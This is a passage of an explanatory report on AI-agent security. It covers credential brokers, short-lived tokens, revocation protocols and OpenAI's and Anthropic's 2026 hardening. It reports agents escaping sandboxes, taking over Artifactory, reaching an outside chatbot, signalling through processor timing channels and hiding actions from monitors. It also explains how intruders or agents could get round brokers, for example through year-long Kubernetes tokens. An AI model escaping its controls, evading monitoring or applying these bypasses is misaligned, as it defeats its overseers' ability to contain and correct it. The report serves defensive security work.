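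4. The decision point signs an approval that fixes the permissions and lifetime, which may be narrower than the agent asked for.
5. The delivery point checks the signature, fetches the company's stored AWS credential from the vault and uses it to get a temporary key that can only read metrics.
6. The agent calls AWS directly with the temporary key.
7. The key expires. The agent cannot renew it and has to make a new request for its next action.
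8. The broker records each stage in a log that allows additions but no changes. If the log is unavailable, the broker issues nothing.

The decision point is not allowed to consider the agent's explanation. An intruder steering the agent could write a convincing one, so Hartman keeps the explanation only for later investigations.

Hartman argues that an intruder who takes over the agent during this request gets one read-only key that expires in less than a minute, and cannot move on to the database, Jira or Slack because credentials for them do not exist yet. This holds if the intruder copies the key and leaves, but an intruder who keeps control of the agent can have it request the other credentials. The decision point would probably approve, since using those services is the agent's normal job.

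That intruder can keep access by requesting a new key just as easily as by renewing the old one. CB4A still improves on the arrangement at Hugging Face because each request must pass a policy check outside the runtime. If the company had written narrow rules, an intruder could keep the monitoring agent's access but could not widen it.

The CB4A broker also plants fake credentials, known as canaries, which no legitimate task uses. If an agent tries one, the broker revokes all of that agent's tokens and alerts the security team. In the time model this could reduce both D and W, since the alarm and the response are automatic. The agents at Hugging Face tried keys from wherever they found them and might well have tried a canary. Canaries won't expose an intruder who has the agent make only ordinary requests, because those requests never use one.

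### What the agent shows before it has a credential

An agent without credentials has nothing to prove its identity with when it first contacts the broker, which engineers call the bootstrap problem. The company could give it a starting password, but that would put a long-lived secret in the runtime that an intruder could use to request everything else.

Hartman relies on SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone), a standard for giving programs identities, and on SPIRE, the software that implements it. SPIRE identifies a program without requiring it to present a secret. It first identifies the machine from evidence about the platform, and then a SPIRE service on that machine identifies the process making the request. If both match what the company has registered, the process receives a short-lived certificate or token as its identity document, which the agent can use to sign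 its requests to the broker.

Kubernetes, which runs containers on clusters of machines, solves the problem in a similar way. Under *KEP-1205* (2019), a design document for its service-account tokens, the machine uses its own credentials to request a token for a container it runs. The token stops working once the container's pod, the small group of containers it is part of, no longer exists.

Both methods shift the problem from identifying the agent to identifying the machine. An intruder who controls the machine can usually get the identities of the programs on it, which is how agents at Hugging Face went from one machine's credentials to the tokens of other service accounts. Hartman's diagram shows SPIRE's local service inside the agent runtime, so an agent that took over the runtime, as one at OpenAI took over its virtual machine, might be able to claim every identity that SPIRE grants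 there. Running one agent per virtual machine would limit such an agent to a single identity. Hartman also requires large companies to use hardware that can verify what the machine is running.

IETF's *AAuth-Bootstrap* (2026), an exploratory draft, describes a simpler option for servers. The agent's identity comes from durable material already on the machine at deployment. If that material is an ordinary key file, an intruder who copies it can pose as the agent until somebody replaces the key.

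None of these methods can establish who is controlling the agent. After a prompt injection, the agent is still the same program on the same machine, so it passes every identity check.

### Exchanging tokens and binding them to a key

AWS or GitHub will not normally accept the agent's SPIFFE identity as permission, so the broker has to turn an approval into a credential that the service recognises. Hartman's general method is OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, a standard procedure in which a program gives a token service one token and receives another with fewer permissions or a shorter life. The delivery point uses the long-lived credential from the vault to make the exchange, and only the new token reaches the agent. The large platforms have their own equivalents, such as AWS's temporary keys and GitHub's tokens limited to particular repositories.

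The broker cannot make a token narrower than the service allows. If a service offers only "read everything" and "write everything", an agent that needs to read one record gets a token that can read everything. Some services offer no short-lived tokens. For these, Hartman prefers that the broker make the calls itself, as Anthropic's proxies do. As a last resort, the broker can give the agent the long-lived credential and schedule its revocation, but if the revocation fails, the agent keeps a permanent key.

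Even a short-lived token can leak, for example into a log that somebody else reads. CB4A therefore uses sender-constrained tokens, based on the DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession) standard. The agent creates a matching private and public key and gives the public key to the delivery point, which ties the token to that key. The agent then signs each call with the private key, and the service rejects the token if the signature is missing or wrong.

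But the private key is in the same runtime as the token, so an intruder who can read the whole runtime gets both. The service also has to support DPoP. Hartman's list of usable tokens includes ordinary bearer tokens from Microsoft's Azure, and AWS's temporary keys work for whoever copies them. Where a service does not support DPoP, Hartman's design sends the calls through a proxy that verifies the agent's signature and adds the real credential. The delivery point, which holds the secrets, runs this proxy, so it has to accept requests directly from agents. This loses some of the benefit of separating it from the decision point.

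Network rules create a similar problem. Hartman recommends blocking agents from connecting directly to brokered services, so that an agent cannot use a credential it picks up elsewhere. But in CB4A's main method, the agent calls the service directly. A company could reconcile the two with a network checkpoint that forwards only calls carrying a token from the broker. If it also required every token to be sender-constrained, it would probably end up sending most calls through a proxy, and CB4A would then look much like Anthropic's design with a stricter approval process. Hartman's minimum version avoids the problem by leaving out sender-constrained tokens.

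### A credential for one approved action

A CB4A token lets the agent repeat a permitted action until the token expires. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (He and Yu, 2026) instead ties each credential to a single action that another service has already approved in detail. The paper focuses on agents that change cloud infrastructure, where one wrong command can delete a database.

In the proposal's example, an agent needs to open port 443 in a firewall to a range of internal addresses. It submits the exact change to an admission service, which evaluates it and signs a certificate. The certificate includes the operation, the target, the parameters, a validity period and a single-use number. When the agent requests the change, the broker checks eight conditions and refuses unless all of them hold. The signature must be genuine, the request must match the certificate, and the certificate must still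 be within its validity period. The company must not have changed its policy or revoked approvals in the meantime. The firewall and its network must be in roughly the same state as when the admission service evaluated the change (the drift condition), and the certificate must be unused (the replay condition). Finally, the cloud platform or the broker's own proxy must be able to enforce each limit in the certificate. For example, AWS's permission rules may be unable to restrict a firewall change to one port, in which case the proxy has to check the port number.

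If all the conditions are met, the broker gets a temporary credential, makes the change and signs a record of the result. Opening a second port requires a new certificate, so an intruder cannot use an approval for one change to make another.

Such exact approvals cause some refusals. He and Yu set the drift check to reject a request if the target's state had changed in any way, then ran it on simulated traffic in which other programs were editing the same systems. The broker rejected 4.2% of requests. Some of the edits were as minor as a new description or tag.

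Their prototype, written in about 4,200 lines of code, ran on AWS. He and Yu took these median times from 5,000 trials of each kind of change:

| | Kubernetes change | AWS firewall change |
|---|---|---|
| Direct call, no broker | 12.5 ms | 85.0 ms |
| Time added by the broker | 28.2 ms | 136.9 ms |
| Estimated total | 40.7 ms | 221.9 ms |

Most of the added time is spent checking for drift and obtaining the credential. A delay of this size hardly matters for a firewall change. However, the table leaves out the admission service, which probably takes far longer when models or people evaluate the proposal.

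The AWS figures are also inconsistent. The paper's conclusion gives the added time as 195 ms, and one passage gives 105.2 ms for obtaining the credential, while the tables give 46.7 ms. Both figures are about 58 ms higher than the corresponding values in the tables, so they probably come from the same earlier measurement of that step.

To revoke approvals, an administrator increases a central counter. The broker reads the counter every five seconds and rejects any certificate issued under an old number. In tests, it was rejecting all old certificates after 2.6 seconds on average and 5.2 seconds at most. This is a very short P for actions that are still waiting, but it does not recall a credential the broker has already obtained. Because the counter is global, stopping one agent this way also cancels every other agent's pending approvals, the same drawback as with OpenAI's shared credential.

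### The lifetimes that platforms allow

He and Yu report lifetimes of 900 seconds for AWS credentials and 60 seconds for Kubernetes tokens. The AWS figure is right, since 900 seconds is the shortest lifetime AWS allows for this kind of credential. The Kubernetes figure conflicts with the platform's rules. According to Kubernetes' *Projected Volumes*, a service-account token that the platform places in a container must last at least 600 seconds. The same minimum appears in Kubernetes' *validation* (2025), the code that checks requests to the interface He and Yu used.

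| Credential | Lifetime in the proposal | Platform's minimum |
|---|---|---|
| CB4A example, AWS | 60 seconds | 900 seconds |
| Sovereign Execution Broker, AWS | 900 seconds | 900 seconds |
| Sovereign Execution Broker, Kubernetes | 60 seconds | 600 seconds |

A standard Kubernetes cluster should have refused to issue a 60-second token, yet He and Yu report thousands of successful trials on Amazon's hosted Kubernetes service. The broker may have stopped using each token after a minute, although the cluster would have accepted it for longer, or the 60-second figure may be a mistake. For planning such a system, a minimum token lifetime of ten minutes is a safer assumption.

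Kubernetes lets a broker tie a token to a pod or a stored secret, so that the token stops working early if somebody deletes that object. A broker could get round the minimum token lifetime by creating a temporary object for each action and deleting it afterwards.

Kubernetes tokens can also last much longer than they appear to. When the developers introduced expiring tokens, they worried that older programs would not load replacements and would stop working. They therefore added a setting under which a program's standard token has a stated lifetime of between one and two hours, but the cluster accepts it for a year. This setting applies to the tokens that Kubernetes puts into containers automatically, and it was on by default in the 2021 version of the design. A company that brokers its agents' access should check for these tokens, because an intruder could bypass the broker and use the year-long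 token already in the container.

AWS's minimum credential lifetime matters more for CB4A than for He and Yu's broker, which keeps the credential instead of giving it to the agent. In Hartman's example, the agent holds the AWS key, so an intruder who copies it can use it for up to 15 minutes instead of one. At the pace of the Hugging Face intrusion, that is enough time for about 80 actions. CB4A can enforce its 60-second limit on AWS only through the proxy, where the broker sets the lifetime of the token that the agent presents.

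### Tests against faults, but not against agents

Hartman does not report any implementation of CB4A. Even his figure for automatic approval, under 10 milliseconds, is a specification and not a measurement.

He and Yu tested their prototype's defences against nine kinds of faulty or hostile request, including altered requests, reused certificates and a lost connection to the revocation service. They ran 1,000 cases of each, and the broker refused all 9,000. These results suggest the checks work as written. But each check follows fixed rules, so running the same fault 1,000 times adds little to running it once.

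A capable agent would look for a request that the designers had not thought of, or attack the broker's own software. Neither Hartman nor He and Yu report a test in which an agent tried this. He and Yu offer a proof that an agent cannot change production systems without a valid certificate, but the proof holds only if the broker is sound and the cloud platform refuses changes from anyone else. OpenAI had relied on a similar assumption about Artifactory, and its agents took that service over. A convincing test would give agents like those a task that the broker's rules prevent them from completing, and let them attempt it for weeks.

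### The broker as a target

Hartman bases his case for a broker mainly on a March 2026 attack on LiteLLM, a program that many companies use to send requests to AI providers. LiteLLM holds keys for dozens of these providers. A group called TeamPCP added credential-stealing code to versions of LiteLLM that companies then installed. Hartman cites an estimate that the campaign took over 300 GB of compressed credentials and affected about 500,000 corporate identities. He blames the practice of keeping many long-lived keys in one place.

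The example also counts against his proposal, because a broker concentrates keys too. Suppose a company has $N$ agents that each use $k$ separate keys. Let $p$ be the chance that an intruder takes over any given runtime in a year, and $b$ the chance that one takes over the broker and its vault. The expected number of stolen keys is

$$Nkp \text{ without the broker}, \qquad Nkb \text{ with it}$$

With 100 agents, four keys each, $p$ = 2% and $b$ = 0.5%, the company loses an average of eight keys a year without the broker and two with it. The broker reduces the average loss whenever it is harder to take over than a typical agent runtime, which is not a demanding standard. But the worst case is more severe with the broker, because an attacker who takes it over gets all 400 keys at once, rather than the four held by a single runtime.

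A broker should be harder to take over because it does not run code that a model has just written. Hartman adds that the delivery point should have no command line and only limited outbound access. But a broker also depends on other people's software, and these measures would not necessarily stop an attack like the one on LiteLLM, which arrived in an update. Agents also kept finding new flaws in Artifactory because it had so many functions, and adding support for dozens of services to a broker creates a similar risk.

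Another reply is to avoid relying on a single decision-maker. A companion paper, *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* (He and Yu, 2026), requires several independent evaluators to approve an action before the system creates any authority to carry it out. One might check written policy, another the current state of the systems and a third the likely damage, with a person added for exceptional cases. A flaw in one evaluator would then not be enough to get a harmful action approved. But all the evaluators examine the same file of evidence, so a false statement in it could mislead them all. The design also assumes that no intruder has taken over the verification system itself, so it does not address the risk to the component that issues credentials.

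Both brokers refuse any request they cannot check, so an outage also stops the agents that depend on them. Hartman expects staff under pressure to create unofficial ways around the broker, and so provides an official one. Two people acting together can bypass the decision point for 30 minutes, and a review must follow. An intruder would have to deceive or impersonate both people to use the bypass, but no policy checks would then apply.

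### Tasks that a policy cannot describe

Hartman argues for a broker partly because agents are unpredictable. An agent may need to write to Slack for one task and administer GitHub for the next, so no fixed set of permissions suits it. Yet the decision point evaluates requests using fixed rules and the agent's past behaviour, and both work best when the agent is predictable. For an open-ended task such as "find out why the website is slow", nobody can list the necessary permissions in advance, and the agent's history may not help.

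The decision point also receives little information about the task. One of the questions Hartman assigns to it is whether the requested permissions suit the task, but the draft bases approval on the agent's identity, the requested service and action, past behaviour and the level of risk. It reasonably excludes the agent's own explanation. As a result, CB4A issues access request by request more than task by task. If a company allows an agent to read customer records and edit spreadsheets, the broker may approve a request for customer records during a job that involves only spreadsheets. A separate monitor should look for mismatches between agent and task, but the minimum version of CB4A does not include it.

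A trustworthy description of the task would have to come from outside the agent. The program that receives the user's instruction could register the task with the broker before the agent starts, and the broker could refuse requests that have no plausible connection to that task. This would work well for routine tasks, but the description for the slow website would have to be so broad that it ruled out very few requests.

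Hartman's remaining answer is to refer unusual requests to people, ideally the team that owns the agent. Having the team judge a request's purpose works better than applying a rule, but an agent with varied work will produce many unusual requests. Anthropic found that people who see many requests tend to approve nearly all of them. CB4A is designed to keep approvers alert by limiting how often an agent can ask, imposing breaks after a run of approvals, and occasionally presenting a harmless request as suspicious. Hartman concedes that technical controls cannot fully solve this problem.

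He and Yu avoid much of the difficulty by requiring approval for one exact change, so their admission service evaluates that change and does not have to predict what the agent will need. But their broker controls only changes, and agents keep standing permission to read the information they need for their proposals. Against an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face, where the escalation consisted mostly of reading, the design's protection would depend heavily on how narrowly a company restricted its agents' read access.

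### Permitted requests with a harmful purpose

An agent can also do harm with the access it is supposed to have. If it may post to an engineering channel, it can post a stolen password or a link to a malicious program there. Under CB4A's main method, the agent sends the message directly to Slack, so the text doesn't pass through the broker. CB4A's proxy could inspect the message, and He and Yu's broker would compare it with an approved version, but a person or model would still have to recognise that it was harmful. He and Yu acknowledge that their broker will carry out a malicious proposal if the admission service approves it.

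Harm can also come from a combination of requests that each look reasonable. An agent whose job is to read a customer list may pass it to another whose job is to send email. A broker that judged each of OpenAI's agents separately would have missed much of what they did together in July. Hartman proposes a system that compares requests across agents, but he places it in the most advanced version of CB4A and expects it to need a learning period. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, which reviews 89 sources, identifies the lack of limits on the combined effect of permitted actions as one of the field's two main gaps.

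A broker that makes the calls itself can enforce some of these limits without assessing the purpose of a request. For example, it can count the records an agent has read that day and stop at a fixed number. Such a limit might have interrupted the export of Cloudflare's support cases. The agent's owner would have to set the number high enough for the busiest legitimate day, and an intruder could take that many records every day until somebody noticed.

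## Revoking access from an agent that has delegated work

A broker can refuse an agent's next request, but it cannot take back work that the agent has already handed to sub-agents or left in queues. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Genliang Zhu and Chu Wang, September 2026) opens with an example in which a controller cancels an agent's task and gets a confirmation, revokes the agent's token and sees its process exit. But a queue has already accepted a message from the agent, and a remote worker can still act on it.

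### How services learn of a revocation

Some OAuth access tokens are only references to a record that the issuer keeps, so a service that receives one has to query the issuer to find out what the token permits. *OAuth Introspection* (Richer, 2015) defines a standard way to do this, and the issuer's response also includes whether the token is still active. If the service queries the issuer on every request, revocation takes effect at the next request. Reusing a response for five minutes reduces the number of queries but adds up to five minutes to P, the time revocation takes to reach every system that accepts the token.

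Other tokens are self-contained and carry their own permissions and expiry time, signed by the issuer. The issuer cannot withdraw its signature once a token is in circulation (API Evangelist, 2026), so the token, like a Kerberos ticket, works until it expires unless the service receives notice of the revocation some other way.

*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) defines the request that a program sends to cancel its own token. The issuer invalidates the token immediately, though the change may reach some of its servers later than others. Issuers must support revoking refresh tokens, but the standard only recommends this for access tokens. If an issuer can revoke only refresh tokens, cancelling an agent's refresh token leaves its current access token working until it expires. Each issuer decides which related tokens a revocation also cancels.

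The issuer's confirmation is weak evidence that a token has been revoked, because the issuer returns the same success code for a token that was never valid. A responder who submits the wrong string therefore gets no warning. The request must also come from the program that received the token, so a security team cannot just send it on an agent's behalf. *Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) proposed a request that a security tool could use to have an issuer cancel all of a user's tokens at once. It was an Internet-Draft, due to lapse on 29 August 2026.

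A login provider can also notify other services that a session has ended, using a message defined in *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025). The message can identify one session, or every session that matches a combination such as a user and a device. Only services that have agreed to exchange these messages receive them. Delivery is asynchronous, so the provider does not wait for each service to react (Tulshibagwale, 2025), and the message's definition sets no delivery deadline. A message can include both the time of the revocation and the time the sender wrote the notice, which would let a receiver measure part of the delay.

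AWS uses a different method for the temporary credentials that programs get when they take on a role, which is a named set of permissions. According to AWS's *Permissions for temporary security credentials*, nobody can revoke these credentials, but AWS checks their permissions at every request. An administrator can therefore add a rule that denies everything to sessions issued before a given time. *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* explains that the console sets this time about 30 seconds ahead to catch sessions that begin while the rule is still spreading. The rule may take a few minutes to take effect everywhere.

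An agent can get around this method. Sessions that start after the cut-off are unaffected, so an agent that can still take on the role can start another unless the administrator removes that ability too. The rule also does not apply to permanent keys, including any that the agent created during its session. Revoking sessions this way cuts off everyone who uses the role, and AWS warns that people may lose unsaved work.

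A company can use a narrower rule if it labels sessions in advance. AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials* describes a label called a source identity, which a program sets when it starts a session. Nobody can change the label afterwards, and it carries over when the session is used to take on another role. A company that gave each agent task its own label could deny that task's whole chain of AWS sessions with one rule, without affecting other users.

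| Method | Delay after revocation | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Service checks with the issuer on every use | Until the next request, plus any delay between the issuer's servers | Related tokens that the issuer does not cancel |
| Self-contained token | Until expiry | Every use before expiry |
| OpenID session message | Until the message arrives and the service acts on it | Services that do not exchange these messages |
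| AWS cut-off time | Up to a few minutes | Later sessions and permanent keys |

### An agent revoked at minute 10

Suppose a company asks an agent to archive 10,000 old customer orders. Services check the agent's own token with the issuer on every use. At minute 2, the agent starts a sub-agent that copies the orders to storage on AWS, using a role session that lasts an hour, AWS's default. At minute 5, it starts another sub-agent, which uses a self-contained token valid for 30 minutes to mark the orders as archived in the sales system. At minute 8, it queues a database job that will delete the original orders at minute 45. The job will run under the database's own account, without any check of the agent's token.

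At minute 10 an administrator revokes the agent's access and refresh tokens.

| Part of the work | Result | When it stops |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | Stops at once | Its next request fails |
| Sales sub-agent | Stops at expiry | Minute 35 |
| Copying sub-agent | Stops at expiry | Minute 62, or within a few minutes if the administrator also sets an AWS cut-off |
| Database job | Continues | Starts at minute 45 and runs to the end |

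The time model needs a separate R and P for each branch. If branch $i$ has a remaining life of $R_i$ and revocation takes $P_i$ to reach it, the work as a whole continues after the administrator acts for

$$\max_i \; \min(R_i,\; P_i)$$

Here the sales sub-agent's value is 25 minutes and the copying sub-agent's is 52 minutes, or about three with the cut-off. The database job has no expiry time and no revocation reaches it, so the maximum has no limit until somebody finds and deletes the job. Even the sales sub-agent's figure is optimistic, because it can queue jobs of its own until minute 35.

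The administrator could also send each sub-agent a cancellation. MCP supports this, as does Agent2Agent, a protocol agents use to give each other tasks. Zhu and Wang point out that both protocols treat cancellation as a request, and that a confirmation does not prove the underlying work has ended. They cite experiments by Khan (2026), who found that cancelled or timed-out work continued in some agent frameworks.

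### Retiring the grant behind the tokens

Zhu and Wang propose a protocol that revokes the original authorisation, which they call the root, together with everything that depends on it. In the example, the root is the company's permission to archive the orders. A central ledger gives each root a version number, called an epoch. Every sub-agent, token, queued job, timer or reservation that can carry the permission forward has a record of the grants behind it. Revocation then goes through these steps:

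1. **Retire the version.** The ledger ends the current version of the grant. In the same transaction it fixes a list of every service the work could reach, called the manifest, and a list of messages already in transit. The issuer now refuses to create or widen any access under the old version, but work that has already started can continue for the moment.
2. **Find the dependent work.** The protocol looks up which grant each sub-agent, token or job actually used.
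3. **Install barriers.** Each service that accepts changes adds a barrier, or fence, to its own log. It refuses any request under the old version that arrives after the barrier. It lets changes it has already accepted finish, and signs a receipt for each.
4. **Match the messages.** Every message between services has a unique identifier. Each one sent must have exactly one recorded outcome, which can be acceptance by a named task, refusal at a barrier or expiry under an enforced deadline.
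5. **Collect signed statements.** Each service reports its barrier, its receipts, any work still open and anything it could not determine.
6. **Combine them.** A verifier checks that the statements cover the whole manifest and refer to the same revocation, then gives a verdict.

In the archiving example, the queued job would have to present the old version of the grant at minute 45, and the database would refuse the deletion. The sales sub-agent would lose access when the sales system installed its barrier, instead of at minute 35. Each service only has to store the lowest version it still accepts, so it doesn't need to call the issuer for every request. A separate number for each root lets a company stop one agent's work and leave the rest running, which the single counter in He and Yu's broker cannot do.

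Some sub-agents work for more than one root. Suppose the sales sub-agent also does a job for the finance department under a separate grant. Stopping it altogether would interrupt finance's work, but leaving it alone might let it keep using the revoked permission. The protocol therefore records which sets of grants are enough for each piece of work. If either grant A or grant B is enough, written $\{A\}, \{B\}$, the work can continue after A ends, but only if it passes a new authorisation check under B and the remaining operation is exactly the same. If the work needs both grants, written $\{A, B\}$, it has to stop when A ends.

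### What counts as closed

A branch counts as closed if it has ended and can cause no further changes, if it has moved to another sufficient grant, or if the service accepted its last change before the barrier and has a receipt. A cancellation message or an exited process is not enough, and expiry is enough only if the service has a trustworthy clock and a known margin of error.

The verifier gives one of three verdicts. "Quiescent" means every branch on the manifest is closed. "Not-Quiescent" means the verifier has evidence of live work, even if other evidence is missing. Otherwise, missing or conflicting evidence produces "Indeterminate", which stands however long the administrator waits.

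The verifier needs the message records because two services can each correctly report that they have no work left while a job is in transit between them.

Some branches stay unknown because no outside check can settle them. Suppose the deletion job was placed in another company's queue, which offers no way to list or block waiting jobs. The verifier observes the same thing whether the job is gone or still waiting to run. Zhu and Wang prove that, with such a service, any verifier will sometimes either report that work has stopped when it hasn't or fail to report that it has stopped when it has. Their verifier therefore reports the branch as unknown.

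Responders can use that verdict to decide where to look next. After the mass revocation at Drift, a report with a category for unknown branches would have listed the overlooked email connections as unknown until somebody checked them.

### The definition and its assumptions

Quiescence means that the revoked grant can no longer cause new changes at any service on the manifest, and that the records account for every change it was still causing when the revocation began. Some processes may still be running.

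In the paper's notation, $c$ is the revocation and $a_c$ the version of the grant that it retires. For a service $p$, $b_p(c)$ is the barrier, and $K_c^p$ is the set of changes that were unfinished at the time of the revocation or that the service accepted from dependent work before the barrier. The grants behind a change $k$ are $\text{auth}(k)$. The symbol $\prec$ means "came before", and $\prec_p$ means "came before in $p$'s own log". The condition $RQ(c)$ requires, for every service $p$ on the manifest,

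$$c \prec b_p(c)$$

$$k \prec_p b_p(c) \quad \text{for every accepted } k \in K_c^p \text{ with } a_c \in \text{auth}(k)$$

Each such $k$ must have a receipt, and $p$ must accept nothing under $a_c$ after the barrier. All dependent work must be closed in one of the permitted ways, and every message on the frozen list must have an outcome. The definition compares the order of events only within a single service's log, because the clocks of different services may disagree.

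Zhu and Wang prove that the verifier never issues a false certificate, given nine assumptions. Those about records include that nobody can forge a signature, that the ledger and barriers survive crashes, and that every piece of work has a complete record of the grants behind it. Those about enforcement include that every change passes through a service that can install a barrier and that the manifest leaves nothing out. Two further assumptions, that services eventually respond and that messages eventually arrive or expire, are needed only to guarantee that the verifier eventually reaches a positive verdict.

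Usefully, the proof does not depend on the agent's cooperation. It still holds if the agent starts new sub-agents just before the revocation or replays old credentials. The manifest is the weak point, because the verifier can issue a certificate while work continues on a service the company never listed. If a listed service does not answer, the verdict is "Indeterminate". OpenAI's agents used accounts on outside services that nobody would have listed beforehand. They also took over Artifactory and its signing key, and the proof does not cover a service whose barrier an intruder controls.

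### A test of the barrier

Zhu and Wang tested a small implementation in 17 cases, with no connection to real outside services. The ledger was a file, and a separate process acted as the worker. In the main comparison, the worker reported that it had scheduled a change before anyone intervened. It then received a cancellation, confirmed it and tried to make the change anyway.

| Control | Late change |
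|---|---|
| Cancellation only | Accepted in 2 of 2 cases |
| Cancellation and a retired grant, no barrier | Accepted in 1 of 1 |
| Cancellation, a retired grant and a barrier | Refused in 2 of 2 |
| The same, after a restart or with an outdated process | Refused in 2 of 2 |

Two cases with missing evidence correctly ended as "Indeterminate". A separately written checker agreed with the outcome of all 17 cases and rejected all 44 records that the researchers had altered to look consistent.

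The job and the cancellation were the same throughout the comparison, so it shows that the barrier stops a late change. Otherwise, it tests only whether the code follows its own rules, on cases its designers chose. The paper gives no timings, so it does not show how long a revocation would take across several companies or how much the extra records would slow normal work. A bigger uncertainty is whether real services would supply the necessary evidence. AWS's cut-off rule resembles a barrier, but ordinary queues and databases do not usually record which grant authorised a job, so a company would have to build that record-keeping itself.

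### Half-finished work

Stopping an agent partway through a task can itself cause damage. Suppose the administrator in the archiving example sets the AWS cut-off, and the copying sub-agent loses access at minute 13 with 6,000 of the 10,000 orders copied. If nobody has found the database job, it deletes all 10,000 originals at minute 45, and the company loses the 4,000 orders that weren't copied. If every branch had stopped at minute 10, the archive would have been incomplete, but the company would still have had all its original orders. It would also have lost nothing if every branch had finished, assuming the agent was working properly. Partial revocation was worse than either, so an administrator who cannot stop everything at once should first stop the steps that destroy data.

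The protocol does not undo changes that a service accepted before its barrier. Zhu and Wang treat repairs as a separate task that needs its own authorisation. They refer to sagas, an idea that Garcia-Molina and Salem published in 1987 for long-running database work. In a saga, programmers provide an action to compensate for each step. An agent whose permission has been revoked cannot run these actions, so another program or a person has to run them under a new grant. Compensating actions cannot recall an email that the agent has sent.

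Letting accepted changes finish avoids some of the damage, but it protects only single changes. If the agent submits the copying and deletion of an order as two changes, a barrier can take effect between them. The agent could keep each order intact by grouping the two into one transaction, which a database carries out completely or not at all, although this is harder when the copy goes to a different service. Larger transactions make revocation slower. If the agent submitted all 10,000 deletions as one transaction and the database accepted it a second before the barrier, all of them would go ahead.

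Whether to let work finish depends mostly on why the administrator is revoking access. If an employee has changed jobs, the company can usually block new work and let the current task end. If somebody may have taken over the agent, every extra minute gives the intruder more time. Let $s$ be the cost of repairing half-finished work, $h$ the harm a compromised agent would do if it were left to finish, and $q$ the probability that it is compromised. Stopping is cheaper when

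$$q > \frac{s}{h}$$

If repairs would take six hours of staff time and the harm would take 100 hours to put right, the administrator should stop the agent if $q$ is above 6%. Few administrators could estimate $q$ that precisely ten minutes into an incident, but the threshold is low whenever the possible harm is much greater than the repair work.

A company can also reduce $s$ beforehand by having agents work in small steps and record their progress, so that another program can resume or reverse the task. Agents with short-lived credentials already need much of this, because a token that expires halfway through a task leaves the same unfinished work as a revocation.

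## OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026: what rebuilding and running these controls costs

OpenAI and Anthropic both rebuilt parts of their research systems in 2026 to limit what an agent could reach if it went wrong. OpenAI did most of this after July, when its agents got out through a shared package service, while Anthropic did most of it before then. Both companies have described the changes and some of the drawbacks, mainly the staff time required and delays to research.

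### OpenAI's new boundaries

Before July, the isolation of agents in OpenAI's research sandbox depended on the security of Artifactory. In the new design, OpenAI assumes that an intruder may take over any single workload, service or machine. High-risk code must run in a virtual machine, which separates it from the underlying computer more firmly than a container does. Separate layers of network rules apply at the sandbox and across the cluster. OpenAI has also added controls to stop a workload or a compromised service from changing its own network boundary or opening a new way out.

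Two layers of protection help most when they fail for unrelated reasons. Suppose each has a 5% chance of failing in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. Adding a 1% chance of a single mistake that disables both raises the total to about 1.25%, five times as much. Agents found the keys to Hugging Face's private network and its code repositories among the same stored secrets, so these seemingly separate obstacles shared a point of failure.

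OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the shared services that agents can still reach. High-risk workloads can no longer use the internet through another service, except for a cached service that some workflows need. Other workloads may fetch live pages only after a case-by-case review. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), OpenAI also reports removing potentially vulnerable shared services and reducing standing privileges. Its technical report lists the network and sandbox measures under "changes made" but describes several as still in progress.

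The report's plan of action gives no credential lifetimes and describes no broker, though OpenAI may use short-lived credentials and a broker without publishing the details. The plan's priorities fit the incident, in which a shorter lifetime for the shared credential would have helped little. But the plan doesn't explain how OpenAI would now cut off one run's access without affecting the others. OpenAI is developing a tool to halt evaluations by workload, agent type or task, which would partly solve this. The tool would not cancel a credential that a run had already copied elsewhere.

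### The September breakout and offline training

About a month after the August post, a configuration error gave a research model in training limited internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The model used the connection to reach another company's chatbot. OpenAI paused training again for 11 days and resumed on 1 October, as The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports.

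During the pause, OpenAI had teams of its own agents attack the new boundaries. After July it had removed many of the connections out of its training environment but kept some for metrics, logging and authentication. In a statement quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, OpenAI said the agents found vulnerabilities in "almost every one of these services".

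An agent has to be able to contact a broker to ask for access, so a broker adds one more connection of the kind in which OpenAI's agents kept finding flaws. Neither Hartman nor He and Yu reported testing their broker against a capable agent, and OpenAI's exercise is close to the test their designs need. The flaws in OpenAI's exercise gave only limited forms of internet access, and OpenAI found no route that agents could easily use while hiding from its monitors. Still, a company that puts a new broker next to a capable agent should expect the agent to find a flaw in it.

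One flaw was in Brotli, a data-compression tool built into much widely used web software. Brotli's developers had fixed the underlying mistake in their source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but released no new version at the time, so a company that promptly installed every official update would still have had the flaw. OpenAI's agents also passed information between isolated environments through timing differences in a shared processor, without a network connection or shared files, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet*. Network rules cannot block that channel. Running each task on separate hardware would remove it but cost much more.

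OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, calls this building an "offline world", in which agents practise browsing on stored copies of web content. A month later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described network and cloud barriers that cut the entire cluster off from the internet, and warned against relying on sandboxing alone. Cutting off the internet entirely is much stricter than the list of approved destinations OpenAI had planned in August.

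There is little outside evidence that the new controls work. The evaluation organisations METR and Redwood Research reported on 22 October that they had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review. Agents could have used one of these weaknesses to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

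### Anthropic's earlier hardening

*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a company-wide security effort that Anthropic began in early April. Its models had become attractive to well-resourced attackers, and its staff were using so many autonomous agents that existing access controls could not keep up. The company reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or customer data. It also retired some shared internal services, as OpenAI did later.

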